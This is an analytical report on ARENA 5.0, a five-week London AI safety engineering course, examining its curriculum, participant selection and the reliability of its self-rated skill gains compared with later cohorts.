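# ARENA 5.0: the 2025 London AI safety engineering course and its impact report

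## The course, the selection and the participants

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a course in London that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on technical AI safety, the research and engineering (as distinct from policy work) meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Callum McDougall founded it. Its fifth run, ARENA 5.0, had 28 participants and ran for five weeks, from 28 April to 30 May 2025. Later runs have been similar. The sixth, in September and October 2025, had 27 participants, and the eighth, in May and June 2026, still went from neural-network fundamentals through interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations to a final project.

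James Hindmarch led ARENA 5.0 and Joly Scriven ran its operations. David Quarel was head teaching assistant, and four others, including McDougall, took turns working with him. Hindmarch and Scriven also wrote the impact report that ARENA published in August 2025, so they were evaluating a course they had just run.

The course is taught at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch. In its call for applicants, ARENA listed some of the tenants: Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety; several other training programmes; and many independent researchers. ARENA estimated that 80 to 100 people were in the building during its fourth run, in autumn 2024. LASR Labs, a research programme in the same office, was still advertising LISA as a hub in 2026.

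ARENA's four success criteria were finding high-quality participants, teaching them machine-learning skills for safety work, integrating them into the existing AI safety community, and speeding up their move into safety careers. The third depends on the course's location. None has a numerical target. The evidence is mostly from two surveys, one before the first day and one on the last, in which participants scored their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). Some questions cover whole subjects, while others name a task, such as finding a circuit, building a DQN agent or designing an evaluation. Scores for these tasks are hard to interpret without knowing what participants did that week.

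### The five weeks

The first week was an optional refresher on neural networks, and 23 of the 28 participants attended. ARENA let people skip it only if staff were confident that those people already knew the material. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, start out random. Training runs examples through the chain, measures the error, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it (backpropagation), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Participants practised this in PyTorch, the programming library that most researchers use, and built types of networks that are common in image recognition.

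The week of 5 to 9 May covered transformers, the design behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. Participants build and train their own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and then analyse a trained one. The techniques include linear probes, which test whether a simple formula can extract a given fact from the model's internal numbers, and sparse autoencoders, which try to separate those numbers into individually meaningful features. The term "circuit" in the survey question also comes from this week's material. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation (a set of components and the connections between them) that is responsible for some behaviour.

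Reinforcement learning followed, from 12 to 16 May. Here nobody gives the network a correct answer. A program, the agent, acts in an environment such as a simple game, collects rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more. Some of the methods on the syllabus adjust the agent's rule for choosing actions directly. A DQN agent instead learns what each action is worth. Its deep Q-network, as Making With Code's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the design, takes in an observation and puts out one number per available action, the Q-value. Training pulls that number towards a target:

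target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the resulting situation, and the last term is the value of the best action a′ available there. The factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the target includes the network's own estimate, early errors can compound, and much of the work in building such an agent goes into keeping the learning stable. The week ended with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a language model on people's preferences between answers. One of the two guest speakers, Liza Tennant of University College London, was also taking the course.

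The fourth week, 19 to 23 May, covered evaluations, which test what a language model can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous. Designing an evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of how a model might cause harm and which ability or tendency it would need to do so. Participants turned this into multiple-choice questions, wrote a pipeline in which a language model generates more of them, and ran tests with Inspect, a software library from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They then built and evaluated agents, meaning language models inside a program that lets them use tools and take many steps. ARENA had written this material for its fourth run because its staff knew of no good teaching materials on safety evaluations.

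Participants spent the last week on a capstone project. They choose a research paper related to the course, replicate its results and extend them if they can, though staff will also support other well-scoped projects. Five days is short for research, and in 2025 the week also included careers talks and conversations with former participants. Still, eight of the 28 named the capstone as their favourite part of the curriculum, tying it with the interpretability week for first place.

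The ARENA 5.0 impact report does not describe any of the participants' capstone projects, although a finished project is the only product of the course that an outsider could judge without asking the participant. After ARENA 4.0, staff linked to two finished projects and thought many of the others could be published with more support. The anonymous comments in the 5.0 report give little detail about the work. One participant was pleased to have trained language models with reinforcement learning and to have reproduced many results on OthelloGPT, a small model that researchers trained on moves from the board game Othello. It is unclear from the comment whether that was a capstone project or an ordinary exercise.

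A normal day began with a lecture on the day's material. Participants then worked in pairs on structured coding exercises, with a short list of required readings and teaching assistants to help anyone who got stuck. Several comments specifically mention the pairing. One participant wrote that partners were "always super helpful" in covering gaps, particularly with PyTorch. Later in a chapter, participants chose from a larger set of exercises according to interest. Researchers from the building gave talks and came to lunch. Everyone filled in a two-minute feedback form at the end of the day. Average daily attendance was 96%.

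### One exercise, step by step

The sample exercise that ARENA showed to applicants replicates *Interpretability in the Wild*. In that paper, Wang and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Redwood Research, studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The task is called indirect object identification because the right continuation, "Mary", is the indirect object. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall describes building the exercise first from *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public TransformerLens notebook by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and then from the paper itself. The steps before path patching come from the notebook.

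GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Its 12 layers add to that list one after another, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes information within each position. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

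On one such sentence, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" under 5%. For a steadier measure, the notebook uses four sentences, each in two versions with the giver swapped, so that any overall bias towards one name cancels out. It then calculates the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The average over the eight prompts is 3.55, which makes the right name more than 30 times as probable as the wrong one.

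Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit difference splits almost exactly into a contribution from each layer and each head. Before layer 7 (counting from zero), the model cannot do the task. Nearly all of the success comes from the attention heads in layer 9, and the two layers after it make the result slightly worse. Only a handful of the 144 heads matter much. Two in layer 9 strongly favour the right name. One in layer 10 and one in layer 11 reduce the model's preference for it, which surprised the people who found them.

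**Patching.** So far this covers only the final stage of the process. To reach earlier stages, the notebook runs the model on a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the bag, so that the answer flips to "John" and the logit difference, still scored for "Mary", falls to −3.55. It then repeats the corrupted run with a single internal value overwritten by its counterpart from the clean run, and scores how far the answer moves back:

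score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A patch scores 0 if overwriting the value made no difference and 1 if it completely restored the original answer. A patch that brings the logit difference to zero scores 0.5. Patching every layer at every position produces a map of where the model holds the information that matters for the answer. Until about layer 7, all of it is at the second mention of the giver. In layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last word, "to".

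The same method works on single heads, and it can separate where a head attends from what information it carries. The heads fall into three groups. Early heads, in layers 3, 5 and 6, detect that one name occurs twice. Middle heads, in layers 7 and 8, carry that information to the final word. Late heads use it to avoid the repeated name and copy the remaining one into the output.

This kind of patching locates the parts but doesn't show how they connect. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to show the connections. It replaces a head's output only along a chosen route, such as from the head straight to the final scores, and leaves its other routes unchanged. The replacement values come from the same sentence with three unrelated names in it. While coding this, McDougall found that there were many variants and some were complicated, so the simplest one, from a single component to the final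 residual stream, became the first exercise. His own replication ended with a function that reproduces the paper's chart of how much each head in the circuit contributes.

The published circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside it is replaced by averages, but it is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the main name-copying heads, performance dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 87% of the original logit difference. The MLPs remained largely unexplained.

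The circuits exercise is a solved problem on a small model, with hints along the way. Nanda concedes in the notebook to "cheating somewhat", since he knows the answer when he forms his hypotheses. Someone looking for a new circuit has to choose the behaviour, invent the corrupted sentence and decide when an explanation is good enough to stop. A participant who reports high confidence in "circuit identification" on the survey could be thinking of either task.

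### Selection

Applications were open from 30 January to 15 February 2025. A coding test ran from 20 February to 1 March and online interviews from 6 to 13 March, which left successful applicants about six weeks to arrange time away. ARENA paid for travel, housing and food but offered no stipend. It chose 33 of about 350 applicants. Five could not come, some because of visas, which left 28 participants, slightly under the 30 that staff aim for.

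In its published guidelines, ARENA asked for applicants who cared about AI safety, had about a year of university-level applied mathematics, programmed well and knew Python. It welcomed all levels of experience. Staff selected for technical aptitude, especially in programming, and for the likelihood that a person would go into AI safety rather than general AI development. The second criterion is awkward for a course like this because the skills it teaches are useful in both fields.

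One unsuccessful applicant commented under the call for applications that the guidelines asked for little knowledge of AI safety, yet the form asked applicants to summarise how a research agenda in the field could fail and to make sense of a paper full of technical terms. ARENA had said in one place that the form would take under an hour and in another that it would take an hour and a half. The commenter had spent about 30 minutes on the rest of the form and estimated that a half-decent answer to those two questions would have taken more than 90 minutes of research. They asked whether being able to answer within the stated time was itself a requirement.

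ARENA answered that it was not. Staff said the time was a rough estimate for someone already engaged with AI safety, and apologised if it was wrong. They did not expect perfect answers, but they wanted evidence of "substantial engagement" with safety research agendas. They thought the questions should not take hours for anyone who consistently followed LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the two websites where much of the field's discussion happens.

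That settles the complaint about the clock, but the complaint about the guidelines is largely right. A good programmer who cared about AI safety but had not been reading those sites met the published criteria and was still at a disadvantage on the form. ARENA may well be right to select this way, because it wants people who will stay in the field. But it also means the cohort was already partly inside the field before the course began, and any claim that the course brought people into it has to allow for that.

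### The cohort

The 28 participants came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia, Georgia, China, the Philippines, India and Singapore. Their backgrounds included data science, pure mathematics, neuroscience and forecasting. Eleven held or were working towards doctorates in technical fields. Eight were already alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and four had published work on AI safety. Four were full-time engineers, and five had more than a year's professional experience as software engineers. These categories can overlap.

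Hindmarch and Scriven write that, drawing on lessons from ARENA 4.0, they "selected more experienced participants on average". The ARENA 5.0 cohort had more academic research experience than the previous one but clearly less professional engineering experience. ARENA counted ten of the 33 participants in the fourth run (30%) as having more than four years as software engineers at top companies. In ARENA 5.0, five of 28 (18%) met a much lower threshold of one year. The number of participants with doctorates rose from four (12%) to eleven (39%).

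The staff probably meant experience in AI safety itself, since they explain the choice by saying it is valuable to train people who could contribute to the field very soon. Eight alignment researchers fit that description, and some participants already had safety jobs or doctoral places waiting. The comparison with ARENA 4.0 is loose, though, because staff counted only full-time alignment researchers for that run, judging from CVs, and give no definition for 5.0. They also publish no average to support the phrase "on average".

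The ARENA 5.0 impact report also calls the shift from engineers to doctorates "not a deliberate choice", and suggests that the weight staff put on engagement with safety topics may have caused it. The two statements are compatible if staff looked for familiarity with the field and found it more often among doctoral students than among working programmers. The result is still odd for a course with "engineer" in its name, and it affects how to read the skill ratings, because a researcher with little professional coding experience and a software engineer with five years' experience have different things to learn from a week of PyTorch.

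## What participants said they learned

ARENA asked the same skill questions in both surveys and treated the change in scores as a measure of what participants had learned. It had no comparison group of similar people who spent those five weeks doing something else. It also didn't test anyone's skills at the end, even by repeating the coding test that applicants had taken to get in.

The text of the impact report describes participants as "significantly more confident" in three subjects, but it gives only averages, with no measure of spread and no significance test. This omission matters with only 28 participants. An average rise from 3.4 to 6.1 could mean that nearly everyone went up by about three points, or that half went up by five and the rest hardly changed. The second case would be a reason to change the teaching. Staff could have checked which it was because they can match each person's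 two surveys, and they noticed that the same two participants gave a 10 both times on a question about careers.

The missing comparison group is a smaller problem than it looks for judging whether participants learned anything. People don't usually learn to build a DQN agent during five weeks of other work, so a four-point rise in that skill is very likely due to the course. A comparison group would have been more useful for showing how much similar people learn from the same online materials on their own, which ARENA estimated from participants' guesses.

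### The ratings

| Skill | Before | After | Rise | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network fundamentals | 6.82 | 8.35 | 1.53 | 48% |
| PyTorch | 5.04 | 7.43 | 2.39 | 48% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.4 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 41% |
| Interpretability task: finding circuits | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 47% |
| RL: understanding core concepts | 4.5 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 71% |
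| RL task: building a DQN agent | 4.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 70% |
| Evaluations | 3.9 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 59% |
| Evaluations task: designing one | 4.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 83% |

The scores are ARENA's. The last column is the author's own calculation, which divides each rise by the number of points between the starting score and 10:

share = (after − before) / (10 − before)

For designing an evaluation, the average rose by 4.8 points out of a possible 5.8, or 83%.

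ARENA calls the improvements in fundamentals and PyTorch "more modest" than the others and explains that the first week is an optional refresher. The scale is also part of the reason, because a group that starts at 6.82 out of 10 can gain at most 3.18 points. Participants gained 48% of that, about the same share as in reinforcement learning and a larger share than in interpretability. Interpretability improved least by this measure, although staff describe it as one of their most successful outcomes. The calculation assumes that every point on the scale is worth the same, but a step from 8 to 9 may well take more learning than a step from 3 to 4.

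The fundamentals figures are also harder to attribute to a particular week. Five people skipped the fundamentals week, and it is unclear whether the averages include them. After the seventh run, ARENA said it counts such people in the data for the week they missed. The second survey was on the last day of the course, so the PyTorch score reflects four more weeks of writing PyTorch code as well as the refresher.

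In all three specialist subjects, participants' scores rose more on the specific questions than on the subject as a whole. The difference was large for interpretability, where scores rose 4.0 points for finding circuits and 2.7 for the field. The obvious explanation is that participants had just worked through a circuit in GPT-2 small, with hints and a known answer, and could reasonably expect to manage it again. Mechanistic interpretability is a whole research field, and a week is long enough to see how large it is. Neel Nanda, whose notebook the circuits exercise starts from, spoke that week, and participants who heard the talk might well have come away with a more demanding idea of what a 10 looks like.

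This makes the answers to the specific questions easier to believe, but also narrower. For example, *how to work through the arena program on your own*, a guide by someone who had recently finished the course in person, recommends the DQN day but notes that the method is mostly no longer used. DQN is still worth teaching because a similar calculation appears inside PPO, a newer method that the course also covers. But the 8.2 for building a DQN agent applies to an exercise, and the 6.4 for reinforcement learning is probably closer to how ready participants felt for work in the field.

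Of the 23 participants who answered an open question about the most valuable thing they gained, 13 mentioned machine-learning skills and knowledge, and seven mentioned being better able to teach themselves in future. One participant wrote that broadcasting, PyTorch's way of combining arrays of different shapes, now "feels more like second nature".

### When the scale moves

A before-and-after comparison assumes that participants mean the same thing by a score both times. Suppose a participant rates herself 4 in interpretability before the course and 7 after it. During the course she met techniques she had never heard of, and she now thinks she began at 2. By her current standard she has risen five points, but the comparison shows only three. Psychologists call this change in what a person means by a score "response shift".

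Response shift makes the course look less effective than it was, but other errors make it look more effective. A participant who rates herself too low at the start, and finds in the first week that she already knew much of the material, will show a larger gain than she made. So will someone who gives generous scores on the last day because she enjoyed herself and wants the five weeks to have been worth it. The ARENA 5.0 averages don't show whether response shift or these other errors had the larger effect.

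ARENA reported after its next run, the sixth, that some participants had said the ratings might not capture how much they had learned, because they realised only during the course what they had been missing at the start. Staff called the issue difficult to solve robustly and pointed to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill in something to overrate themselves.

For the seventh run, ARENA added a question to the final survey asking participants how accurately they had rated their own knowledge five weeks earlier. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated it, underestimated it or rated it about right. When ARENA asked again in the eighth run, most participants thought their first ratings had been broadly accurate, a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, and only two said they had overestimated themselves.

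These answers are evidence against a large hidden gain. If the Dunning-Kruger effect were the main distortion, most participants should have said in hindsight that their first scores were too high, but in the eighth cohort that was the least common answer. Participants who had underestimated themselves would make the average gain look too big. Still, nobody asked the ARENA 5.0 cohort this question. It also covers every subject at once, so a participant who overrated her PyTorch skills and underrated her grasp of evaluations has no good way to answer, and the responses don't give staff a number they could use to correct the averages.

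Asking participants on the last day to rate where they think they started, subject by subject, would produce one. *Assessment of two different types of bias* (Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach, 2014) tested this with 83 medical students in Göttingen on a six-week course about the heart and lungs. The students rated themselves on 33 specific statements, such as knowing the five main risk factors for coronary artery disease, on the first day and again in the last week. In the last week they also rated where they thought they had started. The average gain, calculated as in the last column of the table above, was 58.9% using the first-day ratings and 62.2% using the retrospective ones.

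The response shift was small and uneven. On all seven topics where the students had started out most confident, they lowered their starting ratings in hindsight, by almost a full point on a six-point scale for influenza and high blood pressure. Ratings that had started near the bottom had little room to fall, so they changed little, and a few went up. If ARENA participants behaved the same way, their scores would understate their gains most in fundamentals and PyTorch, where they started highest, rather than in interpretability or reinforcement learning.

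A correction also has a larger effect when the starting score is high, as Schiekirka and colleagues note about their formula. Lowering the starting score by one point would raise the share in the table from 48% to 61% for fundamentals and from 41% to 49% for interpretability.

Retrospective ratings can also be biased, because people expect a course to have taught them something. The Göttingen paper cites an earlier trial in which students rated both their starting and final levels at the end of an ineffective course and reported considerable improvement. ARENA would do best to collect both kinds of rating and publish the difference.

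### Ratings against tests

These self-reports can be trusted only to the extent that people who say they have improved also do better on a test. *Estimating Learning Outcomes From Pre- and Posttest Student Self-Assessments* (Schiekirka, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2013) checked this on the same Göttingen course, using exams closely matched to the 33 statements. When results were averaged across the group, the topics on which students reported the largest gains were mostly the ones on which their test results had improved most, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). The link was much weaker for individual students.

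Students' self-ratings were also about right on the size of the average gain. Grebener, Barth and Anders followed 128 students through a heart and lung course with 27 topics and found a self-rated gain of 67.8%, somewhat above the tested gain of 63.0%.

This result gives some support to ARENA's self-ratings, because ARENA also reports group averages, but two differences weaken the comparison. The Göttingen medical students rated narrow statements that an examiner could mark right or wrong. ARENA's questions about finding a circuit or building an agent are fairly similar, but its questions about whole fields are not. The students also had a graded exam ahead of them, which gave them a reason to find out what they didn't know, whereas ARENA participants had no exam.

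Ratings given at the end of a course also seem more accurate than ratings given at the start. *Correlation of online assessment parameters with summative exam performance* compared 157 students' ratings of their own knowledge in a pharmacology course with their final grades. The correlation was 0.28 for ratings from the beginning of the course and 0.46 for ratings from the day before the exam. If ARENA's participants are similar, the "after" column of the table is more reliable than the "before" column, and errors in either column affect the calculated rises.

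ARENA's staff conclude from average ratings of 6.1 for interpretability and 8.0 for finding circuits that the week turned beginners into "competent practitioners" who can contribute to interpretability research, independently or with others. That may be true of some participants, but it is a claim about performance, and the evidence for it is how confident people felt. This is a common mistake. Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues found in *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* that nearly a third of evaluation studies treated self-rated knowledge as evidence of learning, and they recommend giving such ratings a more limited role. A reasonable reading is that ARENA 5.0 participants learned a good deal in every subject and felt much readier to attempt the exercises they had practised. The ratings are little help in judging how well they would do on an unfamiliar problem.

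### How long it would have taken alone

Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same proficiency by studying on their own. The averages were 2.2 weeks for fundamentals, 3.1 for transformers and interpretability, 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. These add up to 9.3 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching, so by their own estimates the course saved participants an average of just over five weeks. The comparison excludes the capstone week.

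This question is more useful than the skill ratings in one respect, because it compares the course with a realistic alternative. But most participants had not tried to learn the material on their own, so their answers are guesses. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which would make 9.3 weeks too low. The figure could also be too high, because someone who has just given up five weeks for a course may want to believe that it saved a lot of time. It is also unclear from ARENA's figures how many hours of self-study make up a week, which matters a great deal for anyone with a job.

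*how to work through the arena program on your own*, a guide for independent learners, suggests where the extra weeks come from. It was written by someone who had not tried self-study but had seen the course from the inside, most likely in the ARENA 5.0 cohort, since the guide tells readers to apply for the next run by 21 June 2025. In London, participants programmed in pairs for six or seven hours a day. According to the guide, a person alone may not be able to keep up this pace, because they have no partner to take turns with and so get less rest from concentrating. When one partner is stuck, the other often knows how to go on, and if neither does, they can ask a teaching assistant. Someone studying at home should expect to get stuck more often and for longer.

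The guide also shows that the interpretability figure, 3.1 weeks, is ambiguous. That week has about nine days of material, and those days are longer than the ones in other weeks, so even the people in London attempt only some of it. If participants meant the part they had covered in five days, they thought it would take them about three times as long alone. If they meant the whole chapter, which would take nearly two working weeks even at the London pace, they thought it would take less than twice as long.

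People who study alone don't usually try to reproduce the whole course. *ARENA learning experience*, a self-studier's time log from 2023, records a total of 42.7 hours on the materials, which didn't yet include a chapter on evaluations. Four weeks of the London course take roughly 120 to 140 hours. The self-studier skipped a ray-tracing exercise that seemed too advanced to be necessary. The guide also recommends skipping ray tracing, and advises independent learners not to do all the material, since not all of it is equally useful to everyone. In London, participants work in pairs, so everyone has to keep roughly the same pace. A total of 9.3 weeks overstates how long studying alone would take someone who only wants to learn interpretability.

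Anyone deciding between the two can get a more personal answer than the average by timing their own work. The guide suggests doing enough of the prerequisites to move on, then the day on image-recognition networks, then the day on building a transformer, and timing each separately.

### The evaluations week

Of the three specialist subjects, evaluations had the largest rise in participants' ratings. The question on designing an evaluation had the largest rise of all, from 4.2 to 9.0. Participants also estimated that the course saved them the least time in the evaluations week. They thought they could have learned the material alone in 1.3 weeks, about a day and a half longer than it took in London.

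The two results are compatible, because participants can make a lot of progress on material that they could also have learned without the course. If the material is fairly easy, people will learn a lot of it quickly either way. Most of these participants could already program, and much of the week involves writing prompts, calling language models from code and using an existing software library. ARENA's staff take roughly this view. They list the evaluations chapter among the things to improve, because it was the one participants felt most able to get through by themselves, and they say two of its days in particular need work.

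Another possibility is that beginners may not be able to tell when an evaluation fails to measure what they meant it to measure, because it can still run without errors. The circuits exercise has a published answer, and a DQN agent's rewards show whether it is learning, but there is no equally simple way to check an evaluation. Feedback on the eighth run, which used a revised version of the chapter, suggests that this is a real problem. Participants told ARENA that the exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track than those in earlier weeks. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. The guide's author similarly found it hard to know how the exercises on the day about building agents were meant to be solved.

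If participants in 2025 also lacked that feedback, they may have overestimated both how well they could design an evaluation and how easily they could have learned to do so alone. The highest skill rating, 9.0, is for a skill that is hard for a beginner to check. It may also be high because participants filled in the final survey one week after the evaluations material and three weeks after interpretability, so the evaluations exercises were fresher in their minds. Having participants swap evaluations and look for flaws in each other's work would be a simple way to check whether the 9.0 is too high.

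### Whether they would have finished

Asking how many weeks self-study would take assumes that the person finishes. One participant in the eighth run told ARENA that the main benefit of the course was that it "provided the structure and motivation for [learning] to actually happen", not that it made learning much faster. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. One ARENA 5.0 participant had tried working through the curriculum at home, where their momentum "was waning after the first week", but got through it as planned in London.

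For these people, the estimate in weeks understates what the course did, possibly by a lot. For a disciplined learner with free time and a study partner, it may be about right. ARENA can't tell from a question about time how many participants belong to each group. Asking participants how likely they think they would have been to finish would help a little. Completion records from the online version would help more, even though its users are not selected in the same way. After its seventh run, ARENA said it intended to add user accounts and progress trackers to its teaching website, which could supply these records.

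## Changes since the previous course, and comparison with other cohorts

The previous run, ARENA 4.0, took place from 2 September to 4 October 2024. In its impact report, ARENA's staff named four things to improve: the application timetable, the evaluations week, the housing and the support for capstone projects. A year later, Hindmarch and Scriven wrote that the main problems from the fourth run "appear to have been addressed". They had acted on the timetable and the housing, but they again listed the evaluations week as something to improve and reported no extra support for capstone projects.

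### What staff changed

ARENA announced its fourth run only two months before the start and spent the first month choosing participants. Several participants said the remaining month was too little time to arrange five weeks off work, and staff thought they had probably lost good candidates. Staff gave about six weeks' notice for ARENA 5.0 and have done so since. It is hard to see an effect on applications or attendance. About 350 people applied for each of the two runs. All 33 people reported as selected for the fourth run seem to have come, although that figure may leave out anyone who declined. Five of the 33 people selected for ARENA 5.0 and eight of the 35 selected for ARENA 8.0 could not come.

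Some participants in the fourth run said that maintenance problems in their housing or a long journey to the office affected their learning. In response, staff increased the housing budget, booked earlier and visited every property. ARENA cites the 96% average attendance in 2025 as evidence that this worked, but it gave no attendance figure for the fourth run, and people can attend every day even if they sleep badly. A survey question about the housing would have been more useful. The improvement also didn't last. The seventh cohort lived together in a building near the office and liked it, but the eighth had a 40-minute journey from Canary Wharf and rooms without air conditioning during a series of heatwaves.

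Administration had also been a burden in 2024, so staff introduced software for travel and reimbursements and improved the daily feedback form. Participants in ARENA 5.0 rated the logistics 9.5 out of 10, but there is no published score from the fourth run to compare it with. By the sixth run, ARENA was also using participants' comments on the form about their programming partners in an algorithm meant to pair people who work well together.

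Staff held careers sessions in the last week because some participants had found the end of the fourth run abrupt. They arranged three talks with time for questions, offered conversations with former participants, and introduced a certificate for LinkedIn. Participants liked the sessions, but the sessions and the capstone project had to fit into the same five days. After the fourth run, staff had wanted to give more feedback on projects, encourage people to write them up, and help them find collaborators. Some participants in each of the next three runs after ARENA 5.0 asked for a longer capstone.

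Chloe Li had led the fourth run, and Hindmarch, who had worked on its curriculum, took over from her. Scriven became operations lead, a job that ARENA had advertised in its report on the fourth run. James Fox went from director to adviser. No complaint seems to have prompted these changes.

### Reinforcement learning before evaluations

The fourth cohort studied evaluations first and reinforcement learning the week after. ARENA 5.0 reversed the order. Staff gave no reason for the change and saw no substantial difference in how participants engaged with the two subjects.

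The self-study estimates, given here in weeks, allow a rough check:

| Part of the course | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Between the fourth and fifth runs, the estimate fell by 0.5 weeks for reinforcement learning, 0.3 for evaluations, and 0.6 for interpretability, whose place in the course hadn't changed. The sixth run kept the new order, but the estimates for reinforcement learning and evaluations returned to about where they had been under the old one. The new order therefore can't explain the drop in 2025. It is also unclear whether a better order would raise or lower the estimates. It might lower them by making the material easier to follow,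 so that people thought they could have learned it faster alone, or raise them by making the London teaching more effective, so that people thought they had saved more time.

Skill ratings can't settle the question either. In 2024, staff collected them only at the end of the course, on a scale of 1 to 7, so there is no starting score and no reliable way to convert the results to the later scale of 1 to 10.

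The 2024 ratings help to test whether ARENA 5.0 participants rated their evaluation design highly, at 9.0, because they had studied evaluations most recently. In the fourth run, in 2024, participants had studied reinforcement learning more recently than evaluations, but they still rated their confidence higher on the evaluations tasks (6.0 out of 7) than on the reinforcement-learning tasks (5.44). The tasks may have differed in difficulty, but recency seems a weaker explanation for the 9.0 than it would from the 2025 results alone.

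### Five cohorts side by side

| Run | Participants | Enjoyment | Teaching | Exercises | Total self-study estimate (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 5.0 | 28 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 | 27 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 10.8 |
| 7.0 | 29 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 | 26 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

The ratings are out of 10, and the "exercises" column shows how much participants enjoyed them.

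ARENA reported the 9.3 for enjoyment, a rise of 0.2, as its highest score to date. Enjoyment then fell to 8.9 for ARENA 6.0 and rose to 9.7 for ARENA 7.0. Yet staff described ARENA 6.0 as "essentially identical" in structure to 5.0, and ARENA 7.0 as essentially identical to 6.0. Hindmarch and Scriven ran all three, with Quarel as head teaching assistant. If nearly identical courses can differ by 0.8, the 0.2 rise for ARENA 5.0 is not evidence that the changes made the course more enjoyable.

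With fewer than 30 participants, a few low ratings can change the average a lot. In the sixth run, eight participants gave 10 and 13 gave 9, so the other six averaged about 7. If those six had also given 9, the average would have been 9.3, the same as in ARENA 5.0.

Some of the difference may still be real. The seventh cohort, which had the highest enjoyment score, was the one that lived together near the office, and participants said the shared building helped them get to know each other. The eighth cohort also shared a building, but several people thought a closer one would have been better for bonding, and enjoyment was 8.8. Housing may affect enjoyment more than any change staff made to the timetable, though this is a guess based on only two cohorts.

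The teaching score is better evidence of an improvement. It rose by one point between the fourth and fifth runs, more than the enjoyment score changed between the three similar courses. It then fell to 8.7 with largely the same staff, so part of the rise was probably specific to the 2025 cohort, but every later score has been at least 0.4 above the fourth run's 8.3. One likely reason for the fourth run's lower score is that staff were teaching the evaluations chapter for the first time in 2024, and bugs in its code were the most common complaint about it. The fourth cohort was also the largest of the five.

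ARENA thought the drop in the sixth run might have come from different preferences about teaching, such as whether to have lectures. Feedback on the eighth run fits this explanation. About ten of the 26 participants criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, and a similar number praised them.

Participants in ARENA 5.0 also disagreed about the length of the course, with two finding it too short and two too long. In the next three runs, 19 people wanted a longer course (eight in the sixth, five in the seventh and six in the eighth) and two wanted a shorter one. In the sixth run, those who wanted a longer course mostly wanted a second week of interpretability or a longer capstone. ARENA has kept the course at five weeks.

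### Skill gains since 2025

From ARENA 5.0 onwards, staff used the same scale before and after the course, so the rises in skill ratings are easier to compare:

| Skill | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Evaluations | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Finding circuits | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
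| Building a DQN agent | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Designing an evaluation | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

ARENA 5.0's gains in the three subjects look typical, if slightly high. Evaluations had the largest gain of the three in every run.

The rise of 4.8 for designing an evaluation is the exception. No later cohort has come close to it, partly because they all started more confident. The seventh cohort rose from 6.4 to 9.3, 81% of the possible rise, compared with 83% in ARENA 5.0. The eighth rose from 5.0 to only 8.1, or 62%. Participants in that cohort used the revised chapter and asked for clearer guidance, which suggests they may have been more aware than the 2025 participants of what they didn't know.

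ARENA has not interpreted participants' starting self-ratings consistently. When the seventh cohort rated itself higher than earlier ones in reinforcement learning and evaluations, ARENA took this as a sign of a particularly strong group. When the eighth rated itself lower, ARENA suggested that its many doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of how much they had to learn. Either explanation could be right, but if modesty can lower a strong cohort's ratings, high ratings are only weak evidence that a cohort is strong.

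### Errors in the reports

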